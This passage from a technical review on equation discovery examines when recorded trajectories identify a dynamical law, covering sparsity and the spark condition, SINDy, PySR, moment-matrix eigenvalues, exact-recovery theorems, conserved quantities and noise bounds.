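| $x_2$ | $-2x_2$ | $cx_1 + (c-2)x_2 - cx_3$ | $-2x_2$ | $-2x_2$ |
| $x_3$ | $-x_1 - 2x_2$ | $(c-1)x_1 + (c-2)x_2 - cx_3$ | tie: $-x_1 - 2x_2$, $-x_2 - x_3$ or $x_1 - 2x_3$ | $-x_2 - x_3$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $(c+1)x_1 + (c+1)x_2 - cx_3$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ |

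The learner that picks the fewest inputs gets the first two equations right but cannot distinguish between three versions of the third. It chooses a false law for the fourth, because $x_3$ alone fits the data as well as the two true inputs. Under the false law, holding $x_3$ at zero would stop $x_4$ from rising, but in fact $x_4$ would keep rising as before.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in the third equation but selects a false law, $-x_2 - x_3$, because the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2, compared with 3 for both the true version and $x_1 - 2x_3$. This choice depends on the units. If we record $x_3$ in a unit ten times larger, its coefficients in the other equations become ten times larger, so the penalty avoids $x_3$ and recovers all four equations. A researcher could not tell from the recording that they should use that unit.

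Knowledge from outside the recording can help if it suits the system. If we know that $x_3$ influences nothing, $c$ must be zero in every row, and only the true law is left. Qiu and colleagues warn that the wrong kind of constraint either leaves the ambiguity in place or excludes every law. Here, allowing at most two inputs per equation leaves three candidates for the third equation, and allowing only one leaves none.

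The starting state matters as well. From $(1, 1, 3, 0)$, $x_3$ is always $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, and the only linear relation involves all four variables:

$$2.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5x_3 + x_4 = 0$$

Adding a multiple of this to any true equation increases its number of inputs, so the fewest-inputs rule now recovers the whole law. The matrix has two empty columns and is still unidentifiable among all matrices from this start, so we cannot use that kind of unidentifiability to predict whether a sparse learner will succeed. An L1 penalty still fails from this start. For the third equation it selects $-1.2x_2 - 0.6x_3 + 0.4x_4$ over the true version, because the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2.2 instead of 3.

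### The spark condition

In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad, working on representing signals with few components, gave a general condition for a sparsest fit to be unique. It uses the spark, $s$. For a recording arranged as a table with one row per time and one column per variable, $s$ is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. In the recording from $(1, 1, 2, 0)$, no two variables are proportional, but $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are linearly dependent, so $s = 3$.

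Suppose two different equations fit the recording, one with $k$ inputs and the other with $m$. The difference between their coefficients is a linear relation among the variables, so it has at least $s$ non-zero entries. It also has at most $k + m$, so $m \ge s - k$. If $k$ is less than $s/2$, then $m$ must be greater than $k$. An equation that fits with fewer than $s/2$ inputs therefore has fewer inputs than any other equation that fits.

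With $s = 3$, this condition covers equations with one input, including the true equations for $x_1$ and $x_2$. It does not cover the true equations for $x_3$ and $x_4$, which have two inputs. For $x_3$, another equation that fits the data is as sparse as the true one, and for $x_4$, a sparser equation fits. When two quantities decay together, $s = 2$ and the condition does not cover even one-input equations, which is why four equally sparse laws fitted that recording.

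The condition guarantees only that an equation is the sparsest one that fits the recording. The false equation $dx_4/dt = x_3$ also has one input and fits perfectly, so it passes the same check as the correct equation for $x_1$. To conclude that a learned equation is correct, we have to assume that the true equation also has fewer than $s/2$ inputs. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the system, because the recording cannot confirm it.

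The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Starting from $(1, 1, 3, 0)$, the spark is 4, so the guarantee still covers only one-input equations, yet the true two-input equations were the unique sparsest fits. The guarantee applies to minimizing the number of inputs, and an L1 penalty needs stronger conditions to find the same answer.

A trajectory that spans $r$ independent directions has a spark of at most $r + 1$, since any $r + 1$ columns satisfy a linear relation. So a sparse law that confines the system to fewer directions also weakens the guarantee for sparse learners. The guarantee may still cover that law, because its equations have few inputs. In a system of 10 variables with a single linear relation that involves all of them, the guarantee covers equations with up to four inputs, and a random matrix with 80 percent zeros has two per equation on average. But if two of the variables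 never change, their columns are proportional, the spark is 2, and the guarantee covers only equations with no inputs.

Casolo and colleagues do not calculate how often a random sparse law is the sparsest fit to its own trajectory, so it is unclear how much of the law a preference for sparsity recovers in typical cases. C-NODE's better graphs on simulated linear systems suggest that it often recovers some of it. The condition is also hard to check on real data. Finding the spark can require testing a huge number of subsets of the variables, and with noisy measurements no relation holds exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance.

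Recordings from several starting states, or controls that push the system from outside, can remove the relations altogether. But *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) reports that a single controlled experiment determines the law only on the smallest invariant subspace that contains the starting state and the directions in which the controls push.

Stanhope and colleagues extended their criterion to nonlinear laws of the form $dx/dt = M\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is a known list of terms such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$. A trajectory identifies $M$ exactly when the recorded values of the terms satisfy no linear relation. The terms can satisfy such a relation even when the variables do not. On a circular orbit, for example, the position coordinates $x$ and $y$ satisfy no linear relation, but $x^2 + y^2$ is constant, so a list that contains $x^2$, $y^2$ and a constant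 term always leaves some coefficients undetermined.

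## Choosing equations from a list of terms

Few laws are linear, but many, like the prey equation $dA/dt = 0.1A - 0.05AB$, are weighted sums of a few simple terms. A learner with a list of candidate terms only has to find the weights, most of which are zero if the law has term sparsity. However, the list must include the true law's terms, and the terms must behave differently across the recorded states.

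### SINDy, step by step

The method of Brunton and colleagues handles each variable's equation separately:

1. Choose a list of terms. For the predator–prey system, the terms up to second degree are $1, A, B, A^2, AB$ and $B^2$.
2. Calculate the value of every term at every recorded state. This gives a table with one row per time and one column per term.
3. Estimate the variable's rate of change at the same times.
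4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that best matches these rates, by least squares.
5. Set every coefficient smaller in size than a threshold to zero.
6. Fit again with the remaining terms, apply the threshold again, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

Suppose the first fit for the prey gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.002 + 0.096A - 0.003B + 0.001A^2 - 0.048AB + 0.002B^2$$

A threshold of 0.02 removes four terms. The second fit uses only $A$ and $AB$, and their coefficients usually move closer to 0.1 and $-0.05$, because the false terms no longer absorb part of the signal. The loop never restores a term it has removed.

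As with a network's weights, the size of a coefficient depends on the units. Take a population that grows towards a maximum of 100:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - 0.01x^2$$

Suppose a population follows $dx/dt = x - 0.01x^2$. With a threshold of 0.05, SINDy deletes the second term because its coefficient is too small, and the resulting model predicts growth without limit. If we count the population in hundreds, the same law is $dy/dt = y - y^2$, and SINDy keeps both terms.

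Brunton and colleagues suggest trying several thresholds and comparing each resulting model's number of terms with its accuracy on held-out data. They look for the point beyond which extra terms barely improve accuracy. This guards against overfitting, but it cannot rule out a false law that agrees with the true one on all the recorded states.

Step 3 is often the weakest, because few instruments measure rates of change directly. Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 0.01 and the measurements are 0.01 time units apart. Subtracting the previous value from the next one and dividing by 0.02 gives a rate with a typical error of 0.7, almost thirty times the prey's rate of 0.025 in the first example. Measuring more often increases the error in the rate.

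The weak form, which Tang and colleagues use, avoids differentiating the data. Choose a smooth function $w(t)$ that is zero at both ends of a short window, multiply the equation by it and integrate by parts:

$$-\int w'(t)\,x_i(t)\,dt = \sum_j c_j \int w(t)\,\varphi_j(x(t))\,dt$$

Here $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ are the candidate terms and $c_j$ their coefficients. The only derivative in the equation is that of $w$, which we know exactly, and the integrals average out much of the noise.

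*Structure-preserving Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Data-driven Modeling* (Lee, Trask and Stinis, 2021) keeps the list of terms but trains the coefficients like a neural ODE, by comparing trajectories computed from the equations with recorded ones. It adds an L1 penalty and deletes tiny coefficients after every training step. The method found all seven true terms of the Lorenz system from 1,600 simulated trajectories, with coefficients accurate to about 0.01 percent.

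### PySR: a search over whole expressions

Symbolic regression starts from building blocks, such as $+$, $\times$, the variables and adjustable constants, and assembles them into expressions. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a widely used program of this kind. PySR stores each expression as a tree and improves a large collection of them by a process modelled on evolution:

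1. Create 40 populations of 1,000 small random expressions.
2. Draw a few expressions from a population and compare how well they fit. The best one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy at random, or swap branches between two winners. The new expression replaces the oldest one in the population.
4. After many such rounds, simplify the expressions algebraically and tune their constants with an ordinary optimiser.
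5. Keep the most accurate expression of each complexity, move some expressions between populations, and start again from step 2.

PySR replaces the oldest expression instead of the worst to keep a population from settling too early on one kind of formula. It also simplifies expressions only occasionally, because some useful formulas are easiest to reach through a redundant one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals zero, but one random change can turn it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

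Complexity is normally the number of nodes in the tree, not the number of terms. The prey equation has nine nodes when written as $0.1A - 0.05AB$ and seven when written as $A(0.1 - 0.05B)$, but both forms have two terms when multiplied out.

PySR returns a series of equations, from simple and inaccurate to complicated and accurate, and a person or a fixed rule has to choose among them. It can find formulas that SINDy would miss. For example, SINDy can find $v/(1+u)$ only if that exact term, including the 1, is on its list, while PySR can build it if division is among its operations. But PySR's search is random, so two runs on the same data can return different equations. Brunton and colleagues add that symbolic regression takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large systems.

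### Few terms and few inputs

Term sparsity depends on the list of terms, but feature sparsity stays the same however we write the law. The equation $dx/dt = \sin x$ always has one input, but it has one term if the list includes $\sin x$ and infinitely many if the list contains only powers of $x$.

In a small system, an equation can have few terms and still use every variable. The Lorenz-84 model, a simplified description of the large-scale circulation of the atmosphere, is

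$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx_0}{dt} &= -x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 0.25x_0 + 0.25F \\
\frac{dx_1}{dt} &= x_0x_1 - 4x_0x_2 - x_1 + 1 \\
\frac{dx_2}{dt} &= 4x_0x_1 + x_0x_2 - x_2
\end{aligned}$$

where $F$ is a constant that sets how strongly the system is driven. Every variable enters every equation, so the dependency graph has all nine possible arrows. A penalty on the number of inputs would push a learner away from the truth. But with all terms up to third degree, the list has 20 terms per equation, and the law uses only 11 of the 60 possible terms. A search for few terms therefore suits this system.

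In a large system with a short-range list, the two kinds of sparsity, few terms and few inputs, occur together. A second-degree equation with four terms has at most eight inputs, and one with three inputs has at most ten terms. In a system of 1,000 variables, eight inputs and ten terms are both tiny fractions of the number possible.

### What the recorded states can distinguish

Both programs compare candidate equations at the recorded states, so neither can separate two equations that agree there. Gallo and colleagues measure how much two equations disagree by the average squared difference between the rates they give:

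$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(x_n) - g(x_n)\big)^2$$

If $f$ is the sum of the terms $\varphi_j$ with coefficients $c$, and $g$ is the sum of the same terms with coefficients $c'$, this becomes

$$D = (c - c')^\top M\,(c - c'), \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\varphi_i(x_n)\,\varphi_j(x_n)$$

$M$ is called the moment matrix. It is calculated only from the recorded states and the list of terms, unlike the $M$ in the section on linear systems, which stood for the coefficients of the law. If the list contains only the variables, $M$ is the matrix that Qiu and colleagues use to test linear systems, up to a constant factor.

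Each eigenvalue of $M$ measures how much the fitted values change when the coefficients move along its eigenvector. If $M$ has a zero eigenvalue with eigenvector $v$, then $v^\top M v = 0$. This is the average of $(v_1\varphi_1 + v_2\varphi_2 + \cdots)^2$, so the combination is zero at every recorded state. As with a linear relation among the variables, we can then add any multiple of $v$ to the coefficients without changing the fit. As a recording of settled behaviour gets longer, $M$ approaches a fixed matrix that depends only on the behaviour and the list of terms. If that matrix has a zero eigenvalue, recording more of the same behaviour will not make it positive.

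A small positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ makes the corresponding change hard to detect instead of impossible. If the estimated rates have independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, any unbiased estimate of that combination of coefficients has a variance of at least $\sigma^2/(N\lambda)$. To pin it down to a precision $\epsilon$, we need at least

$$N \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2\,\lambda}$$

samples. An eigenvalue 100 times smaller calls for 100 times as many.

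### A population at its equilibrium

Take the law $dx/dt = x - x^2$ and a list with two terms, $x$ and $x^2$. If the population starts at its maximum, $x = 1$, it stays there. Both terms equal 1 at every recorded time, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0. If the coefficients of two laws differ by $a$ for $x$ and by $b$ for $x^2$, then $D = (a+b)^2$, which is zero whenever $b = -a$. All the laws $dx/dt = c(x - x^2)$ therefore fit perfectly. One of them is $dx/dt = -x + x^2$, under which a population slightly below the maximum dies out. Another is $dx/dt = 0$, under which the population never changes. A preference for few terms selects this last law because it has none.

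Gallo and colleagues prove that the problem is general. At an exact fixed point where at least two listed terms are non-zero, for every equation there is another that fits equally well and has no more terms. This remains true even after removing every false term from the list.

Now suppose that small disturbances move the population, so that we record it equally often slightly below and slightly above the maximum. The table shows the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. The last column gives the number of samples needed to estimate the least well-determined combination of the two coefficients to within 0.1, if each rate has an error of 0.1.

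| Recorded populations | Smallest eigenvalue | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.0047 | 211 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.037 | 27 |

A system that keeps moving can also have a zero eigenvalue, as the circular orbit does. On the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, the ten terms up to third degree satisfy three exact relations: the circle's equation, and that equation multiplied by $x$ and by $y$. Gallo and colleagues simulated a system that settles onto this circle, and many laws exactly fitted 600 samples from the circle. When they replaced half of the samples with states recorded on the way to the circle, SINDy and PySR both returned the true law.

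### One law, eight kinds of behaviour

Benchmarks of equation discovery usually compare different systems, so a low score may be due to either uninformative data or a complicated equation. Gallo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the Lorenz-84 equations throughout and changing only $F$. The system settles to a fixed point at $F = 0.5$, repeats either a small or a large cycle for $F$ between about 3 and 6, and is chaotic around $F = 8$. They chose five chaotic settings that differ in how fast nearby trajectories separate.

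For each of the eight behaviours they simulated five trajectories and discarded the first 100 time units. SINDy had the list of 20 terms per equation. PySR could use addition, subtraction and multiplication, with at most 20 nodes, and ran five times on each trajectory. The study varied the number of samples from 20 to 10,000, and the measurement noise from 0 to 20 percent of each variable's standard deviation. It also used three levels of prior knowledge:

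- null: none of the true terms is available;
- overcomplete: the true terms are available among many false ones;
- oracle: only the true terms are available.

The next table gives Soft F1 scores on noise-free data with exact rates of change. A perfect equation scores 1. The overcomplete scores are those with plenty of samples.

| Behaviour | Smallest eigenvalue of $M$ | Overcomplete: SINDy | Overcomplete: PySR | Oracle: SINDy | Oracle: PySR |
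|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Small cycle | 0.00006 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large cycle | 0.0016 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Chaos (five settings) | 0.0017 to 0.0050 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |

The large cycle did as well as the chaotic settings. Among the five chaotic settings, the eigenvalue did not rise with the strength of the chaos, and neither algorithm's scores followed a consistent order. This study found that discovery from a fixed list of terms does not require chaos, although some theorists argue that discovery does.

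The oracle list fixed the failure on the small cycle because it leaves fewer combinations of terms to tell apart. Removing terms from a list can raise the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ but never lower it. Doing so does not help at the fixed point, since any two non-zero terms there are proportional. SINDy scored zero there because every recorded rate is zero, so the best fit has no terms.

The wrong equations mentioned earlier, which had an $R^2$ of 1.00 on held-out data from two of the five small-cycle trajectories, came from the null list. With this list, SINDy had only eight third-degree terms to choose from, such as $x_0^3$ and $x_0x_1x_2$, none of which is in the law. The held-out data were the next 2,000 samples of the same trajectory, so they went round the same loop again. The loop is also small, and any smooth function is close to a constant plus a linear function over a small region.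 The eight cubic terms can combine to imitate the true terms there, although they would give very different rates elsewhere.

Noise lowered all the scores, but it affected the two algorithms differently. With 10 percent noise and rates estimated from differences, SINDy scored 0.55 on the least chaotic setting, 0.44 on the most chaotic and 0.30 on the large cycle. With 20 percent noise, PySR scored no better on the most chaotic setting (0.25) than on the small cycle (0.28), and it scored about 0.47 on both the large cycle and the least chaotic setting.

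SINDy recovered the law of the small cycle, discussed earlier, only with settings chosen from the true coefficients, and noise removed most of that advantage. Those settings scored 0.60 at 2 percent noise and 0.28 at 5 percent. At 2 percent noise, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 to protect small true coefficients reduced the score from 0.45 to 0.21, because more false terms survived.

### Checks on other systems

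Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on Lorenz-96, a five-variable model with 56 candidate terms per equation, which they had not used to develop their measures. This time $M$ had a zero eigenvalue for both cycles and the fixed point. In the chaotic settings the smallest eigenvalue ranged from 0.0014 to 0.0126 and rose steadily with the strength of the chaos. SINDy recovered the chaotic settings from the equivalent of 30 to 45 independent samples, but scored only about 0.10 on the large cycle with the same number. A large cycle had been enough to recover the equations of the earlier system, so the smallest eigenvalue was a better guide to recovery than the type of behaviour.

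The size of an eigenvalue depends on the units, so they also rescaled every term to the same average size, and the same behaviours remained hard. They then tested three more systems, two of which contain a term that no polynomial can express. SINDy scored zero at the fixed points, between 0.08 and 0.44 on the cycles and about 1 in chaos. They had put the unusual term on SINDy's list themselves, so this test does not show that SINDy would work if nobody knew which term to add.

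They also built a score for each algorithm based on how it selects terms. For SINDy, they calculated the chance that each coefficient survives the first threshold. For PySR, they measured how closely false terms can match the true ones along the trajectory, and whether noise hides the difference. Across experiments, the rank correlation between these scores and Soft F1 was 0.90 for SINDy on both Lorenz systems, and 0.82 and 0.87 for PySR. The scores help to explain failures but cannot predict them in practice, because calculating them requires the true law. The SINDy score also reproduces part of the algorithm, which partly accounts for its high correlation.

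A researcher can calculate the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ before running any search, but Gallo and colleagues have not tested it as a predictor on its own. They also note that all the systems were simulated, with no random disturbances and every variable recorded. They add that five chaotic settings per system are too few to establish a trend and that the study did not include neural networks.

### Guarantees of exact recovery

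Two theorems state conditions under which a list-based method must find the true law. Tran and Ward (2016), in *Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data*, consider recordings in which some measurements are badly wrong, for example because an instrument temporarily failed, and the rest are exact. Their method uses an L1 penalty on the errors to look for coefficients that leave errors at as few times as possible.

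They prove that this recovers every coefficient with high probability if the recording is long enough and not too much of it is corrupted. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The law is a polynomial, and we know its maximum degree.
- The system has three variables and belongs to a class of chaotic systems similar to the Lorenz system.
- The attractor has a dimension greater than two.

The third assumption prevents a zero eigenvalue. The points where a nonzero polynomial in three variables equals zero form a set of dimension at most two. An attractor of higher dimension cannot fit inside that set, so no combination of the listed terms can vanish along the whole trajectory. The Lorenz attractor only just qualifies, with a measured dimension of about 2.06. A cycle has dimension one and does not qualify, but the large Lorenz-84 cycle was still enough to recover the equations, so the assumption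 is stricter than necessary.

The theorem assumes sparse corruption and otherwise relies on the moment matrix, so the law need not have few terms. As a corollary, Tran and Ward show that the least-squares fit in SINDy has a unique solution on clean data of this kind. In a simulation of the Lorenz system with 5,000 measurements, 72 percent of them corrupted, every coefficient was accurate to within 0.05 percent. Shorter recordings gave worse results, and the theorem does not specify how long a recording must be because its constants depend on the unknown attractor.

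Term sparsity is essential to the second guarantee, which covers recordings with fewer measurements than candidate terms. Schaeffer, Tran and Ward (2017), in *Extracting sparse high-dimensional dynamics from limited data*, study second-degree laws in which each equation has at most $s$ of $N$ possible terms. The experimenter starts the system from $K$ random states, spread evenly over a box, and each time records just long enough to estimate the initial rate of change. Among all the coefficients that fit, the method chooses those with the smallest sum of absolute values. For any given equation, this is exactly right with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if

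$$K \ge 9\,C\,s\,\ln(N)\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

where $C$ is a constant that is the same for all such systems. If the rates contain errors, the error in the coefficients is at most proportional to them.

The random starting states matter because they affect $M$. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrite the list in Legendre polynomials, chosen so that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the box. Averaged over all possible starting states, $M$ is then the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 1 and $D$ is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients.

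The matrix calculated from the sample still has many zero eigenvalues when there are fewer measurements than terms. This does not rule out finding a sparse equation here, because the combinations that vanish on random states involve many terms. The spark is therefore high, whereas at a fixed point it is at most 2.

In one test, Schaeffer and colleagues used a Lorenz-96 system with 50 variables. Each equation had 1,326 candidate terms, of which the true law uses four. With five closely spaced measurements from each of 80 random starting points, they recovered the tested equation 90 percent of the time. When measurement noise exceeded about 6 percent, the four largest coefficients no longer matched the four true terms.

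SINDy's thresholding is not designed for so little data. On a population model with 100 variables and 5,151 candidate terms, it returned between 579 and 653 terms with coefficients around 10,000, while the true equation has four terms. A higher threshold removed every term.

Knowing which variables can appear in each equation reduces the data needed to recover it. For the same type of model with 1,000 variables, each equation has 501,501 candidate terms, and recovery needed 95 random starts. Under the assumption that each variable depends only on itself and its ten nearest neighbours, 25 starts were enough.

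Choosing random starting states requires control over the system, which an astronomer does not have. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also tried a single chaotic trajectory of the 50-variable system, with 500 measurements far enough apart to be nearly unrelated. The method found the right terms of the first equation, with coefficients within 0.3 percent. But no theorem covers this case, because the recorded states depend on the unknown law.

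Both theorems assume that every true term is on the list. A researcher who is unsure can lengthen the list. For three variables, it grows from 20 terms at third degree to 35 at fourth and 56 at fifth. Each added term lowers the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ or leaves it unchanged, so a list that is more likely to contain the true law also needs more varied data to single it out.

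## What a model with no fixed form can learn: coverage, chaos and conserved quantities

A neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous vector field without starting from a list of terms. If training does not penalize inputs or terms, the candidates are therefore in effect all continuous functions. How much a recording can determine about the dynamics then depends on which states it covers.

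### Sets of uniqueness

Scholl and colleagues' criterion is that a recording identifies a law if the zero function is the only candidate function that equals zero at every recorded state. Mathematicians then call the recorded states a set of uniqueness for the class of candidate functions. For example, any two different points are a set of uniqueness for straight lines $a + bx$, because a line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere.

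Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, call a dynamical law discoverable if at least one of its trajectories identifies it. If the law is assumed only to be continuous, this requires a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every state. Suppose a recording misses a ball around some state. A "bump" function equals 1 at the centre of the ball, falls steadily to zero at its edge, and is zero everywhere else. Adding any multiple of it to the law changes nothing at the recorded states. Bumps can be infinitely smooth, so this ambiguity remains even if the law is required to be smooth.

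A finite recording traces a curve, and with two or more variables a curve always misses some open region of states. Only an endless trajectory could come close to every state, and in the plane even that is impossible, because trajectories cannot cross and so none can fill a region. So no recording of the predator–prey system identifies its law among all continuous laws.

Analytic functions are much more rigid. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do. An analytic function that is zero on any ball, however small, is zero everywhere, so no bump is analytic. A network with analytic units such as tanh computes an analytic function, but it can approximate a bump as closely as we like, so this rigidity gives little protection in practice.

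Scholl and colleagues worked out the conditions for each class in 2022. They write that the literature on equation discovery had previously mentioned the problem only once, in the soliton example of Rudy and colleagues, and that nobody had treated it theoretically. The table applies their conditions to a recorded trajectory that goes round the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$.

| Candidate laws | A recording identifies the law exactly when | Does the circle qualify? |
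|---|---|---|
| Linear | the variables satisfy no linear relation | yes |
| Polynomials of any degree | the variables satisfy no polynomial relation | no |
| Analytic | the variables satisfy no analytic relation | no |
| Continuous | the recording comes arbitrarily close to every state | no |

### The harmonic oscillator

A frictionless mass on a spring follows, in suitable units,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x$$

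where $x$ is the position and $y$ the velocity. From $(1, 0)$ the state goes round the unit circle, where $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 0$. We can therefore add $(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ times any function to either equation without changing the fit. Write $q$ for $x^2 + y^2 - 1$. All four laws in the table fit the recording exactly, but they disagree about what happens from $(2, 0)$.

| Law | Motion from $(2, 0)$ |
|---|---|
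| $dx/dt = y$, $dy/dt = -x$ (true) | circles at radius 2 with period 6.28 |
| $dx/dt = y + qy$, $dy/dt = -x - qx$ | circles at radius 2 with period 1.57 |
| $dx/dt = y - qx$, $dy/dt = -x - qy$ | spirals in to radius 1 |
| $dx/dt = y + qx$, $dy/dt = -x + qy$ | escapes to infinity by $t = 0.15$ |

The recording does not show whether the oscillator would return to its cycle after a push, stay on a new one, or diverge.

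A second recording, at radius 2, helps only if we limit the degree of the candidate polynomials. A false term must now contain the factor $(x^2+y^2-1)(x^2+y^2-4)$, which has degree four, and each further circle raises the degree by two. Two circles therefore identify the law among polynomials up to third degree, and six circles do so up to tenth degree. Without a limit on degree, no finite number of circles is enough.

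### Conserved quantities

The oscillator is hard to identify because $x^2 + y^2$ never changes along a trajectory. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that every analytic law with a non-constant analytic conserved quantity $Q$ has the same problem. If $Q$ equals $c$ throughout a recording, then $Q - c$ is zero at every recorded state, so we can add any multiple of it to the law without changing its values there. With several recordings, we can add multiples of the product $(Q - c_1)(Q - c_2)\cdots$ instead.

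This rules out many familiar systems, including our predator–prey example, in which $AB^2e^{-A-B}$ is conserved. It also rules out a frictionless double pendulum, which moves chaotically but conserves energy. Shumaylov and colleagues use a double pendulum as an example of a discoverable system, although their theorem excludes it if there is no friction. They explain in a note that such systems are not chaotic under their definition, because each trajectory stays on a surface of constant energy.

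Knowledge of the physics can make the law identifiable again. For example, they prove that one recording identifies the oscillator if we already know that its velocity $(dx/dt, dy/dt)$ is always perpendicular to $(x, y)$ and equal to it in length. These two facts leave only two possible velocities at each state, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so the recording is needed only to determine the direction. Knowing that $x^2 + y^2$ is conserved is not enough, because the speed of rotation could still depend on the radius, as in the second law in the table.

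### The Lorenz attractor and systems that settle down

The dimension argument that Tran and Ward used for polynomials also works for analytic functions. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, just above the required 2, so Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that a trajectory that comes close to every part of the attractor is enough to identify the Lorenz law among all analytic laws. It is not enough to identify the law among all continuous laws, because the trajectory stays away from most of the state space.

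The margin of 0.06 is small, and the attractor looks almost like a surface. An analytic function can therefore be tiny everywhere on the attractor without being exactly zero, and measurements may not be precise enough to rule it out.

A later version of the paper shows that trajectories approaching an attractor can also identify the law. In a system with $d$ variables, if the attractor's dimension is greater than $d - 2$, almost every trajectory that approaches it is enough to identify the law among analytic ones. With two variables, any attracting cycle meets this condition. This agrees with the experiment of Gallo and colleagues, in which states recorded on the way to a circular cycle made the true law recoverable.

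Some systems that come to rest are also discoverable. With light friction, the oscillator's state spirals in to the origin, crossing every straight line through the origin infinitely often, at points that accumulate there. An analytic function that is zero along the spiral must therefore be zero on each of these lines, and so everywhere. By contrast, the system $dx/dt = -x$, $dy/dt = -2y$ moves from $(1,1)$ to the origin along the curve $y = x^2$. We can add any multiple of $y - x^2$ to its law without changing this trajectory, so the recording does not identify the law.

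These results for analytic laws have little bearing on real data. If an analytic function is zero along any stretch of a trajectory, it is zero along the whole trajectory. A perfect recording of a hundredth of a turn of the spiral therefore identifies the law as well as the endless spiral does, but nobody could recover the law from it in practice, because many other laws would fit almost as well.

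### Predicting rates outside the training region

Shumaylov and colleagues also tested fitted laws at states outside the training data. They fitted the laws from a list of terms using ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients. They then measured the relative error in the predicted rates of change at 300 random points in a box that extended beyond the recorded range of each variable by 30 percent on each side.

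For Lorenz-96 with 40 variables, the list had 12,341 terms per equation. The system becomes chaotic when its forcing exceeds about 4.2. In the chaotic settings, they fitted the recording length needed for an error below 10 percent as

$$T_{\min} \approx 431 + \frac{782}{h}$$

where $h$, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, measures how quickly the chaos separates nearby trajectories. This gives 1,213 time units at $h = 1$ and 509 at $h = 10$, so stronger chaos meant that shorter recordings were enough.

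The experiment is weak evidence about networks with no fixed form, because the list of candidate terms included the true ones. Ridge regression also keeps every term, so it needs more data. By favoring equations with few terms, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered an equation of a 50-variable version of the system from 500 measurements, although their list was shorter.

The same procedure failed on the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving through a galaxy:

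$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = p_1, \quad \frac{dq_2}{dt} = p_2, \quad \frac{dp_1}{dt} = -q_1 - 2q_1q_2, \quad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = -q_2 - q_1^2 + q_2^2$$

The system's energy is conserved, and the error stayed around 0.9 or higher for recordings of up to 2,000 time units. Shumaylov and colleagues call the system structurally undiscoverable in this formulation, but the failure depends on their list of terms, which went up to fourth degree. The energy $H$ is a third-degree polynomial, so if its recorded value is $E$, the list contains every term of $H - E$ and of the products of $H - E$ with each variable. This gives five exact relations among the listed terms.

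A list of terms up to second degree contains every true term and none of these relations, so a chaotic recording identifies the law on this list if it spreads through part of the energy surface, as it appears to do at higher energies. A search for the fewest terms also works on the longer list, because no true equation has more than three terms. Every relation on that list involves at least seven terms, so the spark is seven, and an equation with up to three terms that fits is the sparsest one.

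### Noise

For a finite list of $p$ terms, Shumaylov and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a least-squares fit to noisy data. The recorded states must form a set of uniqueness for the list, which is equivalent to the moment matrix $M$ having no zero eigenvalue in the limit of a long recording. The system must also forget its past exponentially fast. The error is then at most a constant times

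$$\delta_v + c\left(3\delta + 4\sqrt{\frac{2pK}{\gamma \eta T}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \eta$. Here $\delta$ and $\delta_v$ are the largest errors in the states and in the rates, $T$ is the length of the recording, $K$ and $\gamma$ describe how fast the system forgets, and $c$ depends on the law and the list.

A recording four times as long halves the last term, but the other terms do not shrink, because the theorem allows errors that always point in the same direction. For an infinite list, the fit also needs a penalty on the coefficients. In the best case, the proven bound on the error then shrinks like the square root of the bracketed quantity, so halving the part due to limited data takes a recording 16 times as long. Both bounds apply to the error averaged over the attractor. The error elsewhere can be much larger if some combination of terms nearly vanishes on the attractor.

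*Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) develops tests for whether a noisy recording identifies the law at all. The tests are for partial differential equations, which govern whole profiles such as a wave. For linear laws, the test makes a table of the candidate inputs, here the height $u$ and the slope $u_x$, and calculates the ratio of the table's smallest singular value to its largest. Without noise, this ratio is zero for an ambiguous recording. The paper then derives how large noise could make the ratio for an ambiguous recording, and how small it could make the ratio for an identifiable one.

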